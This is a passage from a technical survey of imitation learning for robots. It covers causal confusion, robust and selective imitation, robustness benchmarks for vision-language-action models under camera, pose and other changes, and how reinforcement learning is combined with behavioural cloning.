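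The second row is the strongest evidence about the cause. With the same table and camera as in the first row, correcting a single input raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The policy had evidently tied its movements to absolute heights, which always corresponded to the right movement during training because the table never moved. Across three tasks of picking up and placing objects, removing the arm position from the policy's inputs and using wide-angle cameras raised the average success rate at new heights from 0% to 85%.

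This remedy works only if the policy outputs movements relative to the hand's current position, so that the same image corresponds to the same movement at any height. The cameras must also show everything relevant to the task, which is why the ordinary wrist camera did worse at 90 cm.

Irrelevant objects can have a similar effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other, with six other cubes on the table. When they removed the six cubes, performance dropped drastically, although the task would be no harder for a person.

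*CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. The right motion was horizontal or vertical, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but the horizontal one appeared mostly with a white background. In the tests, the background was always white. The method estimated that the horizontal pulls in front of a white background were causing failures. Training on a rebalanced half of the data gave a success rate of 84%.

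### Finding the real cause

De Haan and colleagues also proposed a general way to find out which inputs matter. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so it could act as a different policy for each subset. Then they ran some of these policies in the environment and used the total reward from each run to estimate which inputs to keep. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough to identify the correct inputs and recover most of the lost reward. *Adversarial imitation* needed about 1,500 runs to do as well in Hopper. This method trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and uses RL to train the learner to fool the classifier.

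In a version without rewards, the expert labelled the states where the subsets disagreed most. On the same two tasks, this version achieved more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries, but it did not work on the Atari games. Both versions need more than recordings, because someone has to run the policy or question the expert.

It also works better when each input carries a separate piece of information. When the researchers blended MountainCar's inputs, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. This is a serious limitation for camera images, where no single pixel corresponds to a brake light. Chen and colleagues argue that the inputs don't need to be separate in principle. They applied the same idea to the image features of a modern robot policy, and the modified policy did substantially better than the ordinary version once the six cubes were gone.

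*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a single misleading cue, the previous action. According to the paper, de Haan and colleagues had shown their remedy only in simplified environments, with a cue they had added themselves. Knowing in advance that the cue is the previous action allows a simpler method that needs no access to the environment during training.

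Removing history avoids the cue but also discards useful information. With observations from the last second, a driving policy could detect that the car was slowing less than usual and infer that the road was wet. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often makes them worse. Past actions are only part of the reason, because a policy can also pick up other irrelevant patterns in a long series of images. The method in *BPP* keeps only a few meaningful past frames.

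### Training for the worst case

A developer with recordings from one environment can still try to prepare the policy for others, without rewards or additional experts. *Distributionally robust* imitation considers a set of possible dynamics and trains the policy for the least favourable of them. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, start from this objective:

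min over π, max over T in 𝒯, of the average of L(π(· | s), π_E(· | s)) over states s drawn from d_T.

Here π is the learner's policy and π_E is the expert's. L measures how far apart their actions are, and d_T is the distribution of states that the expert would visit under the dynamics T. The set 𝒯 contains all dynamics for which, given any state and action, the probability of any group of next states differs from its original value by at most ρ.

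A small example shows what the objective changes. Suppose 95% of the recorded states are calm and 5% are gusty, and the developer can choose between two policies:

| | Error in calm states | Error in gusty states | Average error at 5% gusty | Average error at 25% gusty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1% | 10% | 1.45% | 3.25% |
| Policy Y | 2% | 4% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Ordinary cloning selects X. If the set of possible dynamics allows up to 25% of states to be gusty, the robust objective selects Y, which is somewhat less accurate than X in normal weather but more accurate in bad weather.

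The learner has no data from the other dynamics, so it simulates them by giving some of the recorded steps more weight. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if each transition changes by at most ρ, the expert's overall distribution of transitions shifts by at most ρ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Their method alternates between finding the weights, within a limit of this kind, that maximize the learner's error and training the learner on the weighted recordings. The weights must also satisfy the *balance equation*, which requires the weighted visits to each state to match the weighted transitions into it. This excludes patterns of visits that the expert could not produce under any dynamics.

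The limit can quickly become too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, a ρ of 0.002 allows a shift of 0.2, but a ρ of 0.01 allows a shift of 1, which is the largest possible.

Reweighting also cannot make up for states that are missing from the recordings, and it keeps the expert's original action as the target in every state. In the braking example, the robust objective could make the policy copy the dry-road driver more accurately near the stop line, but it would not make the car brake earlier. Reweighting can help when changed dynamics make rare recorded states more common, as with the gusts.

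### What the tests found

Agrawal and colleagues tested their method, BE-DROIL, on four simulated walking and running robots. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning in the normal version of each task. For the tests, the researchers changed gravity, joint stiffness or damping, friction, or motor range. They compared BE-DROIL with ordinary cloning and with DRBC, an earlier robust method that does not use the balance equation.

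Ordinary cloning got much worse, and on Hopper the robot fell over even after moderate changes. DRBC declined more slowly. BE-DROIL kept the highest rewards on Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant, but on HalfCheetah its rewards fell more than DRBC's when damping or friction increased. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to using settings tuned on Ant for every robot, while DRBC had separate settings for each. Early attempts at retuning removed most of the difference.

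In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) apply the same objective to a *behaviour foundation model*, which first learns from a large set of exploratory movements in a single environment, without any particular task. The model can produce many policies, and a short list of numbers, called the task vector, selects one of them. Imitation then only requires finding the vector whose policy best matches the demonstrations. The robust version chooses this vector for the worst case.

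The tests covered 12 tasks on three simulated robots, with four demonstrations per task. RBFM-Light is a simpler robust version that leaves out the balance equation, which RBFM-Heavy includes. Both did better than the non-robust choice of vector in most settings, and their advantage grew with the size of the change. RBFM-Heavy usually did best. Finding a policy took 5 minutes with RBFM-Light and 10 with RBFM-Heavy, compared with more than 6 hours with BE-DROIL. These times exclude the pretraining that all the tasks share.

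Both robust versions also beat BE-DROIL when a walking robot became heavier, but this comparison is less informative because a pretrained behaviour foundation model generated the demonstrations, and a learner of the same kind could probably reproduce them more easily. The comparison with the non-robust choice of vector avoids this problem because both sides use the same pretrained model. The benefit also depended on the amount of exploratory data. No method was clearly better with 100,000 recorded transitions, and the differences became consistent only at a million.

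### Changes outside the set

If the real dynamics lie outside the set, the worst-case guarantee no longer applies. In the 2026 experiments, Agrawal and colleagues varied the size of the set for a four-legged robot that had to jump on ground of different stiffness. With a small set, the robot did best on the original ground but got sharply worse as the ground changed. Its performance declined more gradually with a large set, but was slightly worse on the original ground.

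The right size therefore depends on how much the environment will change, which a developer with recordings from only one environment does not know. Agrawal and colleagues used 0.8 throughout, the value with the best trade-off in this experiment, which included results from the changed environments.

*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) goes further than reweighting but assumes more. Its training also considers states near the expert's path. It estimates the expert's action in those states by linear extrapolation from the nearest recorded state, which requires knowing how the expert's action changes with the state. Recordings do not normally contain this information. During deployment, a separate controller compares the movement it predicts with the actual movement and adjusts the commands to cancel the difference. This correction requires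 a model of the normal dynamics. It could help when a familiar state needs a different action, provided that the commands can counteract the disturbance.

They tested the combination on a simulated drone that had to fly in a circle next to a forbidden area, after training on ten expert flights. A standard policy followed the circle without disturbances but strayed when they were added. Adding the controller brought it closer to the circle again. The drone entered the forbidden area in all three cases. Only the full method kept it out, by deliberately leaving the expert's path. Its training also penalises predicted positions too close to the boundary. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose the size of the uncertainty set by experiment, so how large to make it remains an open question.

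### Stopping when the recordings run out

A learner can also respond to an unfamiliar state by stopping. In *selective imitation*, as Goel and colleagues define it, the learner can stop at any point in the task. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do about as well as the expert until it stops. The first requirement rules out a policy that never starts, which would meet the second.

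Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses two kinds of recordings. One is ordinary demonstrations from the training environment. The other is recordings of the same expert in the test environment that show the states but not the actions, such as dashcam videos without the steering angles. When each policy always acts the same way in the same state, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps every candidate policy that reproduces all the actions in the demonstrations, and it picks any one of these as the base policy.
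2. It goes through the recordings from the test environment and finds where each of the other candidates would first disagree with the base policy.
3. It selects a small group of these candidates as *validators*.
4. In use, the car follows the base policy for as long as all the validators agree with it, and stops before acting in the first state where one of them does not.

In the snow example, driver A's and driver B's policies both fit the dry-road recordings. If A's is the base policy and B's is a validator, the car stops when the back slides out, because the two policies disagree there.

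The true expert is one of the candidates from step 1, but the algorithm can't identify it. So for every candidate, on nearly all the recordings, at least one validator must disagree with the base policy no later than that candidate does. Suppose an opponent draws a candidate at random and the algorithm draws K validators from the same distribution. Each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the opponent's candidate disagrees before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, that is 5%. A standard theorem about two-player games turns this into a way of drawing validators that works whichever candidate is the expert. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task or the number of candidates.

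With n recordings of each kind, the chance of stopping in the training environment and the extra cost in the test environment both shrink roughly as √(log |Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and cost is measured as a fraction of the largest possible. As in Foster and colleagues' result for cloning, a longer task adds no separate penalty. However, the constants are large. With 1,000 candidates and 40,000 recordings of each kind, one setting of the algorithm uses up to 140 validators and is guaranteed, with 95% probability, to stop in at most about 5% of training drives and to have an extra cost in the test environment of at most about 24% of the maximum.

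If the expert or the candidates act partly at random, a single disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities along the drive and stops when the total passes a threshold. The guarantee for this version improves much more slowly with data, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to run the full procedure.

Goel and colleagues simplified this version and tested it on the lunar-landing game. The demonstrations came from a game without wind, and the test added wind and a stronger push at the start. With 30 recordings of each kind, three validators and a suitable threshold, the learner rarely handed control to the expert in the original game but did so much more often in the wind. The average cost was lower than that of plain cloning, partly because the expert finished many of the landings. Raising the threshold reduced the number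 of handovers and moved the cost back towards that of cloning.

### The limits of stopping

SeqRejectron needs state-only recordings from the changed environment, so it cannot protect against a change that nobody has recorded. Someone must already have driven in the snow, and the developer must know about the change before deployment.

There is also no general limit on how often the policy stops in the test environment. Goel and colleagues can bound this only by adding a term for how different the expert's states are in the two environments. If the states do not overlap, the policy could stop every time and still satisfy the bound. Stopping may be acceptable for a car that can pull over or hand control to a person, but the basic guarantee does not count costs after the car stops. Goel and colleagues give a separate guarantee for when the expert takes over and finishes the task.

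The main guarantee also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The braking example violates this if the state contains only distance and speed, because a sensible driver 50 metres from the line keeps going in the dry and brakes in the wet. An extension of the method allows different experts in the two environments, but its guarantee requires a single policy that nearly matches both, and no such policy exists here. Every validator must fit the dry-road recordings, so at 50 metres they all agree that the car should keep going. They can start to disagree only once the car is braking and its speed is unusually high for its distance from the line, by which point it can no longer stop in time.

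## How much performance do copied policies lose under small changes?

Researchers used to test imitation algorithms mostly in the environment that produced the demonstrations, so a policy could score well by memorising that environment. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) kept the demonstrations fixed and changed one feature of the test at a time.

In MAGICAL, a small robot with a gripper drives around a flat square area and pushes coloured blocks. MAGICAL has eight tasks, such as pushing a block into the opposite corner or sorting blocks by colour, and all the demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement. The tests shift the robot and the objects by up to 5% of the possible range, place them at random, change the blocks' colours, shapes or number, or slightly alter the friction and motor strength. Scores range from 0 for a robot that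 does nothing to 1 for a perfect one.

| Algorithm | Unchanged | Shifted by up to 5% | Random positions | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| WGAIL-GP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

GAIL is the standard form of adversarial imitation, and WGAIL-GP is a variant that measures the difference between learner and expert in another way. Each algorithm had ten demonstrations per task, and the two adversarial ones also trained for a million steps in the original arrangement. The scores are averages over tasks of very different difficulty, so small differences between algorithms mean little. But all three lost most of their score when the objects were placed randomly. On some tasks the robot repeated one movement wherever it started, and new colours often made it freeze or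 drive the wrong way.

By default, the cloned policy also trained on slightly shifted, rotated and recoloured copies of the images. Without these copies, its score fell from 0.56 to 0.37 on the 5% test, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 with random positions. The copies helped with a slightly different view but did little when the task needed a different movement.

### Seven changes to a robot's task

MAGICAL's policies learned from very little data. Current vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from large pretrained networks, which could make them less fragile. Most tests of this use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks for one robot arm, divided into four suites of ten. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took models that had learned from LIBERO's demonstrations and made seven kinds of change to the tests:

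- The camera that films the scene moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- The arm starts in a different pose.
- A language model rewords the instruction.
- The light changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.
- The walls, floor or table have a new texture.
- Blur or fog degrades the images.
- Extra objects appear, or the target object is in a different place.

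The table gives success rates in percent for eight of the ten models. All of them had fine-tuning on LIBERO as a last step.

| Model | Earlier training and design | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 970,000 robot recordings; scene camera only | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA with a wrist camera and continuous actions, output in chunks | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
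| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | As above, scene camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 |
| π₀ | Varied robot data, including recoveries from mistakes | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| π₀-FAST | Variant of π₀ that outputs compressed action codes | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 |
| NORA | Recordings from many robots; scene camera only | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 |
| UniVLA | Abstract actions learned from video | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
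| WorldVLA | Image-and-text model that also learns to predict the next image | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 |

On average across the ten models, moving the camera lowered performance by about 62 percentage points and changing the starting pose by about 60. Degraded images lowered it by 40 points, changes in lighting or object layout by about 30 each, reworded instructions by 25, and new textures by 23. RIPT-VLA, one of the two models missing from the table, adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT and scored within three points of OpenVLA-OFT on every change.

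All the models in the table learned by imitation, so imitation alone cannot explain the differences between them. When the camera was moved, π₀-FAST succeeded about four times as often as π₀, so the way a model outputs its actions may matter a lot.

Layout changes had an effect similar to the one in MAGICAL. Several models lost little performance when extra objects appeared, but all did much worse when the target object moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the object usually was instead of what it was.

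Much of the loss also depends on what the training data covered. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra recordings, which included every kind of change except new starting poses and moved targets. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training angles were only five degrees from the test angles. Success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the fine-tuned model in *LIBERO-RIG* on hardware faults that the extra recordings had left out, such as a badly calibrated arm. It scored within two points of OpenVLA-OFT without the extra training.

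Newer models lose less, but moved cameras and new starting poses still reduce their success most. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0, which had no extra training on changed scenes, and found a success rate of 96.8% on LIBERO and about 80% on LIBERO-Plus. The rate was about 94–95% with new textures or lighting, 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% from a new starting pose.

### The wrist camera

LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera, so a model that also has a camera on the robot's wrist keeps one familiar view and can score well without being able to cope with an unfamiliar one. When the scene camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The wrist view also helps explain why lighting changes did so little harm to some models. Three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time with the scene camera blacked out, but almost never with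 both cameras blacked out.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* removes this confound by masking the wrist view in both training and testing. After fine-tuning on images from one fixed camera, π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, had a success rate of 91.1% from that viewpoint and 16.8% on the camera tests of LIBERO-Plus. A version trained on images of the same moments from varied viewpoints reached 79.8% on the camera tests and did no worse from the original viewpoint. Adding a penalty for responding differently to two views of the same moment raised the camera-test result to 87.2%. So most of the original loss came from having a single viewpoint in the training data. However, the new viewpoints came from the same families of camera positions as the tests, so the tests were no longer far out-of-distribution.

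A model that depends on its wrist camera can also perform worse if that camera moves. When Cui and colleagues rotated the camera by 15 degrees and slid it 30 mm along its mount, π₀.₅'s success rate fell from 96.9% to about 19%.

### How large is a small change?

A success rate with a moved camera is hard to interpret without knowing how far the camera moved. π₀ averaged 57.5% success in LIBERO-RIG, which moved the scene camera 5 to 50 degrees around the scene, but 15.8% under the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, some of which were larger.

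Fei and colleagues measured the rates in the table above on 14,000 changed tasks, then removed those that all or most of the models solved. Results on the released benchmark therefore do not estimate how often an ordinary disturbance causes failure. They also graded each task's difficulty by how many of four models failed it, so those four models as a group must do worse at higher levels, whatever the physical change.

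Cui and colleagues instead set the size of each change in physical units. They made eleven kinds of change to the robot's hardware and set-up, each in five sizes, and ran every combination of change, size and suite 500 times per model. The rates below are averages over eight models and all eleven kinds of change.

| Size | Turn of the scene camera | Shift of the robot's base | Success over all changes |
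|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0 cm | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2° | 1 cm | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 2 cm | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 5 cm | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 10 cm | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 15 cm | 50.9% |

The smallest changes did little harm. At the middle size, moving the scene camera 20 degrees around the scene lowered success to 44.8%, while making every movement 20% too strong or too weak lowered it only to 90.8%.

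The models' training and design also mattered. X-VLA outputs the hand's target position, while the others output a movement from the hand's current position. Slightly rotating the direction in which the arm moved hardly affected X-VLA, perhaps because each new command could correct the remaining error. But X-VLA was among the worst when the scene camera moved, averaging 29.5% over the five sizes.

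A low score could also mean that the change made the task impossible. Cui and colleagues checked for this, for example by replaying human demonstrations with the commands corrected for the fault. In about 5% of the runs with a changed camera, a relevant object was out of view. But OpenVLA-OFT's score on one suite fell to 23% when the camera moved 35 degrees, even though every relevant object remained visible.

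A large number of runs can make such results look more precise than they are, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all 168,000 runs at the middle size were independent, the 95% interval around 76.7% would be 76.5–76.9%. Treating each task as the independent unit widens it to 74.2–78.9%.

### Points lost and fraction kept

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances of the images, instructions, arm readings, commands and objects, each at three strengths. Each model made 200 runs without a disturbance and 13,200 with one.

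| Model | How it produces actions | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | Refines random noise into a chunk of actions | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | Fills in blocks of action codes | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CogACT | Separate diffusion module for actions | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Refines random noise, with settings for each type of robot | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
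| OpenVLA-OFT | Predicts a chunk of actions directly | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| AVA-VLA | Predicts actions directly, using the task's history | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| UniVLA | Translates abstract actions into robot commands | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

CogACT and AVA-VLA had almost equal success rates without disturbances, but differed by nearly nine points with them. The ranking can also depend on the measure. UniVLA lost fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT (39.3 against 43.9) but kept a smaller fraction of its original success, because it started from a lower success rate. Someone choosing a robot needs the absolute success rate, while the fraction kept is more useful for comparing how sensitive two models are.

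Blocking part of the image reduced success the most, and the models kept 33% of their original success on average. They kept 39% with noise in the reported position of the hand, 46% with motion blur, 48% with delayed commands and 78% with extra objects in the scene. Individual models can be far from these averages. With motion blur, UniVLA kept 2% of its success and TBD-VLA kept 69%.

LIBERO-MOR may overstate the overall losses, because even the mildest disturbances lowered π₀.₅'s success rate by about 26 points on average. Light JPEG compression of the images reduced it from 97% to 74.5%, and none of the 22 mildest disturbances left it above 76%. Yet it rose from 75.5% with one extra object to 93% with five. So many unrelated disturbances are unlikely to each lower success by more than 20 points at their mildest, so the test procedure itself may have lowered the scores. Every task had a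 limit of 220 steps, while other tests allow up to 520 for the longest tasks. But the same limit applied to the undisturbed runs, so it does not explain the gap by itself. Comparisons between disturbances are probably more reliable than the total loss.

### Position noise and delay

Even comparisons between disturbances do not always hold across tests. LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG both tested the same released version of OpenVLA-OFT and added random errors of about 5 cm to the reported position of the hand. Success was 11.5% in LIBERO-MOR and 94.7% in LIBERO-RIG. LIBERO-MOR used larger errors in the hand's angle, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

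Cui and colleagues found that the effect of position errors depends on which part of the system receives them. On one suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of runs when the position reported to the policy was off by 2 cm, but in 47% when the same errors reached the controller that moves the arm. LIBERO-MOR describes its noise as affecting only the policy's inputs, so the disagreement remains unexplained. Two other models, NORA and MolmoAct, were unaffected in LIBERO-RIG, but only because they do not use the arm's reported position.

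Delay is a clearer problem, though it may be better to fix it outside the policy. In LIBERO-MOR, a five-step delay cut the models' success rates to between 16% and 45% of their original values. In a trial by Cui and colleagues, a 400-millisecond delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of their scores because the robot's control software can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting new actions from the policy.

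Changing the command rate can cause a similar failure. LIBERO's demonstrations use 20 commands a second. At five a second, each command has four times as long to take effect, and in one example the same eight commands moved the hand 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. Average success fell to 15%. OpenVLA-OFT normally carries out eight actions before it receives a new image, and at the slower rate it kept only 10% of its usual success. It kept 80% when it received a new image after every two actions. The network and its training were the same in both cases, so most of this loss came from acting too long on an old image.

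### Do the models use the instruction?

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction hurt performance less than any other change except new textures. This might be because the models understand the new wording, or because the instruction hardly affects what they do. To find out, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT then did about as well as before on the suite where the robot puts a named object into a basket, and got significantly worse only on the suite of long tasks.

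When the scene stayed the same but the goal changed, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still reached for the soup. The images alone had been enough to identify the task during training, so this is another form of the causal confusion described in the previous section.

Other results show that instructions affect some models. In LIBERO-MOR, adding one distracting clause to the original instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 92.5% to 0.5% and AVA-VLA's from 95% to 1.5%. The other five models kept about 60% to 73% of their success. The OpenVLA-OFT version in this test had learned all four suites together, whereas Fei and colleagues' main version had learned them separately. Learning them separately may have made the instruction less necessary.

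A small performance loss after rewording an instruction is therefore weak evidence that the model understands it. The evidence is stronger if the model also changes its behavior when the instruction asks for something different.

### Several changes at once

Outside a simulator, the camera, the lighting and the robot may all change at once. If two changes each leave a success rate of 75%, multiplying the rates gives an estimate of 56% for both together. But the same cases may fail under both changes, so the share that passes both separate tests can range from 50%, if the failures never overlap, to 75%, if they overlap completely.

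Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, therefore followed individual cases. They took 400 combinations of task and starting arrangement and applied six changes, first one at a time and then all together with the same settings. The changes affected the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, wording and the accuracy of the arm's movements. They did this for six policies at three levels of severity, and compared three rates:

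- P, the product of the six separate success rates.
- C, the share of cases that passed all six separate tests.
- S, the success rate with all six changes together.

The gap between the simple prediction and the result then splits into two parts: S − P = (C − P) + (S − C).

The first part, C − P, was positive at every severity for the five policies with enough successes to analyse, so failures tended to fall on the same cases. This is partly expected, because a policy will usually fail all six tests on a case that is too hard even without any change, and the product counts that failure six times.

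The second part, S − C, shows whether the combination does extra harm. It differed clearly from zero in 10 of the 18 pairs of policy and severity, but not always in the same direction. At the middle severity it was −11 points for VLA-JEPA, a model that also learns to predict future states, and +5.5 for SmolVLA, a small model whose released version had only an eighth of its published training. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the runs with different random seeds, the result stayed clear for VLA-JEPA but not for SmolVLA.

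The difference can also be near zero when many individual outcomes change. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 13.5% of cases passed every separate test but failed the combined one, and 13.75% failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. The net difference was only 0.25 points, although the separate and combined results disagreed in more than a quarter of cases.

Fei and colleagues had already tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that they consistently did more harm than the separate effects predicted. In Sawada and Kasahara's test at the middle severity, the same model did better than the product of the separate effects predicted. The two studies combined different numbers and sizes of change, and Fei and colleagues' calculation also allowed for failures in the unchanged task. Neither result gives a general rule for predicting the combined loss.

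Testing each change separately can still miss most of the failures that occur when the changes are combined. At the mildest severity, VLA-JEPA failed 13% of cases with all six changes together, and it had passed three quarters of those cases under every change alone.

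## How is reinforcement learning combined with imitation?

A cloned policy that misses a cup because the table is lower than usual does not learn from the failure, but reinforcement learning (RL) can use the result to adjust the policy.

This might help with small changes for three reasons. The policy practises in the states that its own errors create, so it can learn to recover from them, as with DAgger. A reward also distinguishes between departures from the expert that matter and those that don't. In the braking example, cloning penalises a policy for braking earlier than the expert, but a reward for stopping before the line does not. Finally, the goal can stay the same when the actions needed to achieve it change. On a wet road, the goal is still to stop before the line, but braking at 30 metres is no longer the right way to do it.

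Researchers combine the two methods in four main ways:

| Design | What it needs besides demonstrations | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Clone first, then fine-tune by RL | A reward, and an environment to practise in | One policy that starts as the clone |
| Train on both objectives at once | The same | One policy that balances copying and reward |
| Keep the clone and train something beside it | The same | The clone, plus a second policy or a correction |
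| Infer the reward from the demonstrations | An environment to practise in | A policy, and sometimes a reusable reward |

### Clone first, then fine-tune

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, describe this design as standard practice in both robotics and language modelling. A common algorithm for the second stage is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It repeats four steps:

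1. The current policy performs the task, usually in many parallel copies, and the computer records the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each action, the algorithm estimates the *advantage*, A, which is how much better things went than one would expect from that state. A second network, trained alongside the policy, predicts what to expect.
3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in several passes over the same data.
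4. The algorithm discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

The advantages describe the old policy's behaviour, so they become unreliable if step 3 changes the policy too much. PPO therefore limits the benefit of each change. If r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the action contributes this amount to the objective:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

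where "clip" replaces any r outside the range by the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy braked early with a probability of 0.10 and the advantage was positive. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more benefit. For a negative advantage, the benefit stops at 0.08. If training has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the limit does not apply, and the next pass can correct the mistake.

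Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated control tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. These policies started from scratch, so the tests measured the stability of training but not how well PPO preserves what a clone has learned. The limit applies to each round separately, so an action's probability could still rise from 0.10 to about 0.62 over ten rounds.

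Fine-tuning can also specialise the policy to the environment it is trained in. Suppose RL continues to train the dry-road braking policy in a dry-road simulator that rewards stopping before the line and gives a small bonus for arriving quickly. The expert braked 30 metres before the line, although 25 are enough. This safety margin delays arrival and never prevents an accident in the simulator, so RL pushes the policy towards 25. On a wet road, the car would then cross the line at 51 km/h instead of 46. If the simulator also included wet roads, the same reward would train the policy to brake much earlier.

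### Too little variety to explore

RL can only reinforce actions that the policy sometimes takes. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that a policy cloned from an expert may never take some of the actions the expert would take.

Suppose an expert turns left at a junction in 80% of drives and right in 20%, and five recorded drives pass through it. The probability that none of them includes a right turn is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In that case, a clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies never turns right. If roadworks later block the left-hand road, RL that samples only from this clone never tries the right turn, however long it runs. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks with too few demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes close to the expert.

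Adding random actions in every state can help RL explore, but it also disrupts the policy in states where the policy already acts correctly. Even if only 1% of actions are random, 63% of 100-step attempts contain at least one. To preserve the clone's performance, random actions must be so rare that RL needs a very large number of attempts to benefit from them.

*Posterior behavioural cloning* adds variety only where the demonstrations leave the expert's behaviour uncertain. It starts by treating all possible expert policies as equally likely and then takes the average of those policies, weighted by how well they explain the recordings. For a state with n recordings, of which n(a) show action a, the averaged policy takes that action with probability

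(n(a) + 1) / (n + number of possible actions).

If there are four possible actions and two recordings show the same one, each of the other three has a probability of 1/6. With 96 such recordings, that probability falls to 1/100. The theoretical version mixes a small share of this averaged policy into the clone, at most 1% for a task of 100 steps. The mixture's guaranteed performance is as good as the clone's, up to a constant factor, and it can still try actions that the expert takes but the recordings don't show.

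A robot rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so counting is impossible. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train several networks on random resamplings of the demonstrations. Where the networks disagree, the expert's action is uncertain. The researchers then train a diffusion policy on the expert's actions plus noise, with more noise in the uncertain states.

They compared this policy with an ordinary clone and with one trained with the same amount of noise everywhere. The table gives average success rates on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. For the RL stage, they recorded practice attempts and used them to learn which actions tended to lead to success. At each step, the policy then proposed several actions and took the highest-rated one.

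| | Ordinary clone | Equal noise | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.2% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| After 1,000 practice attempts | 33.1% | 43.1% | 55.1% |
| After 2,000 practice attempts | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

The three policies were about equally good at the start, so the later differences probably come from the variety of their actions. Equal noise also helped a lot, and it did slightly better than posterior cloning after 1,000 attempts on one task outside this set, moving a can. When a real robot arm had to pick up a banana, 100 practice attempts raised the clone's successes from 2 to 10 out of 20 and the posterior policy's from 4 to 16.

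None of these tests changed the environment between the demonstrations and the practice. The method might help with some changes, such as a new starting position that few recordings cover, but it would do little for the car on the wet road. The dry-road recordings all show the same action 50 metres from the line, so the method adds almost no variety at the point where the car needs a different action.

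### Forgetting during fine-tuning

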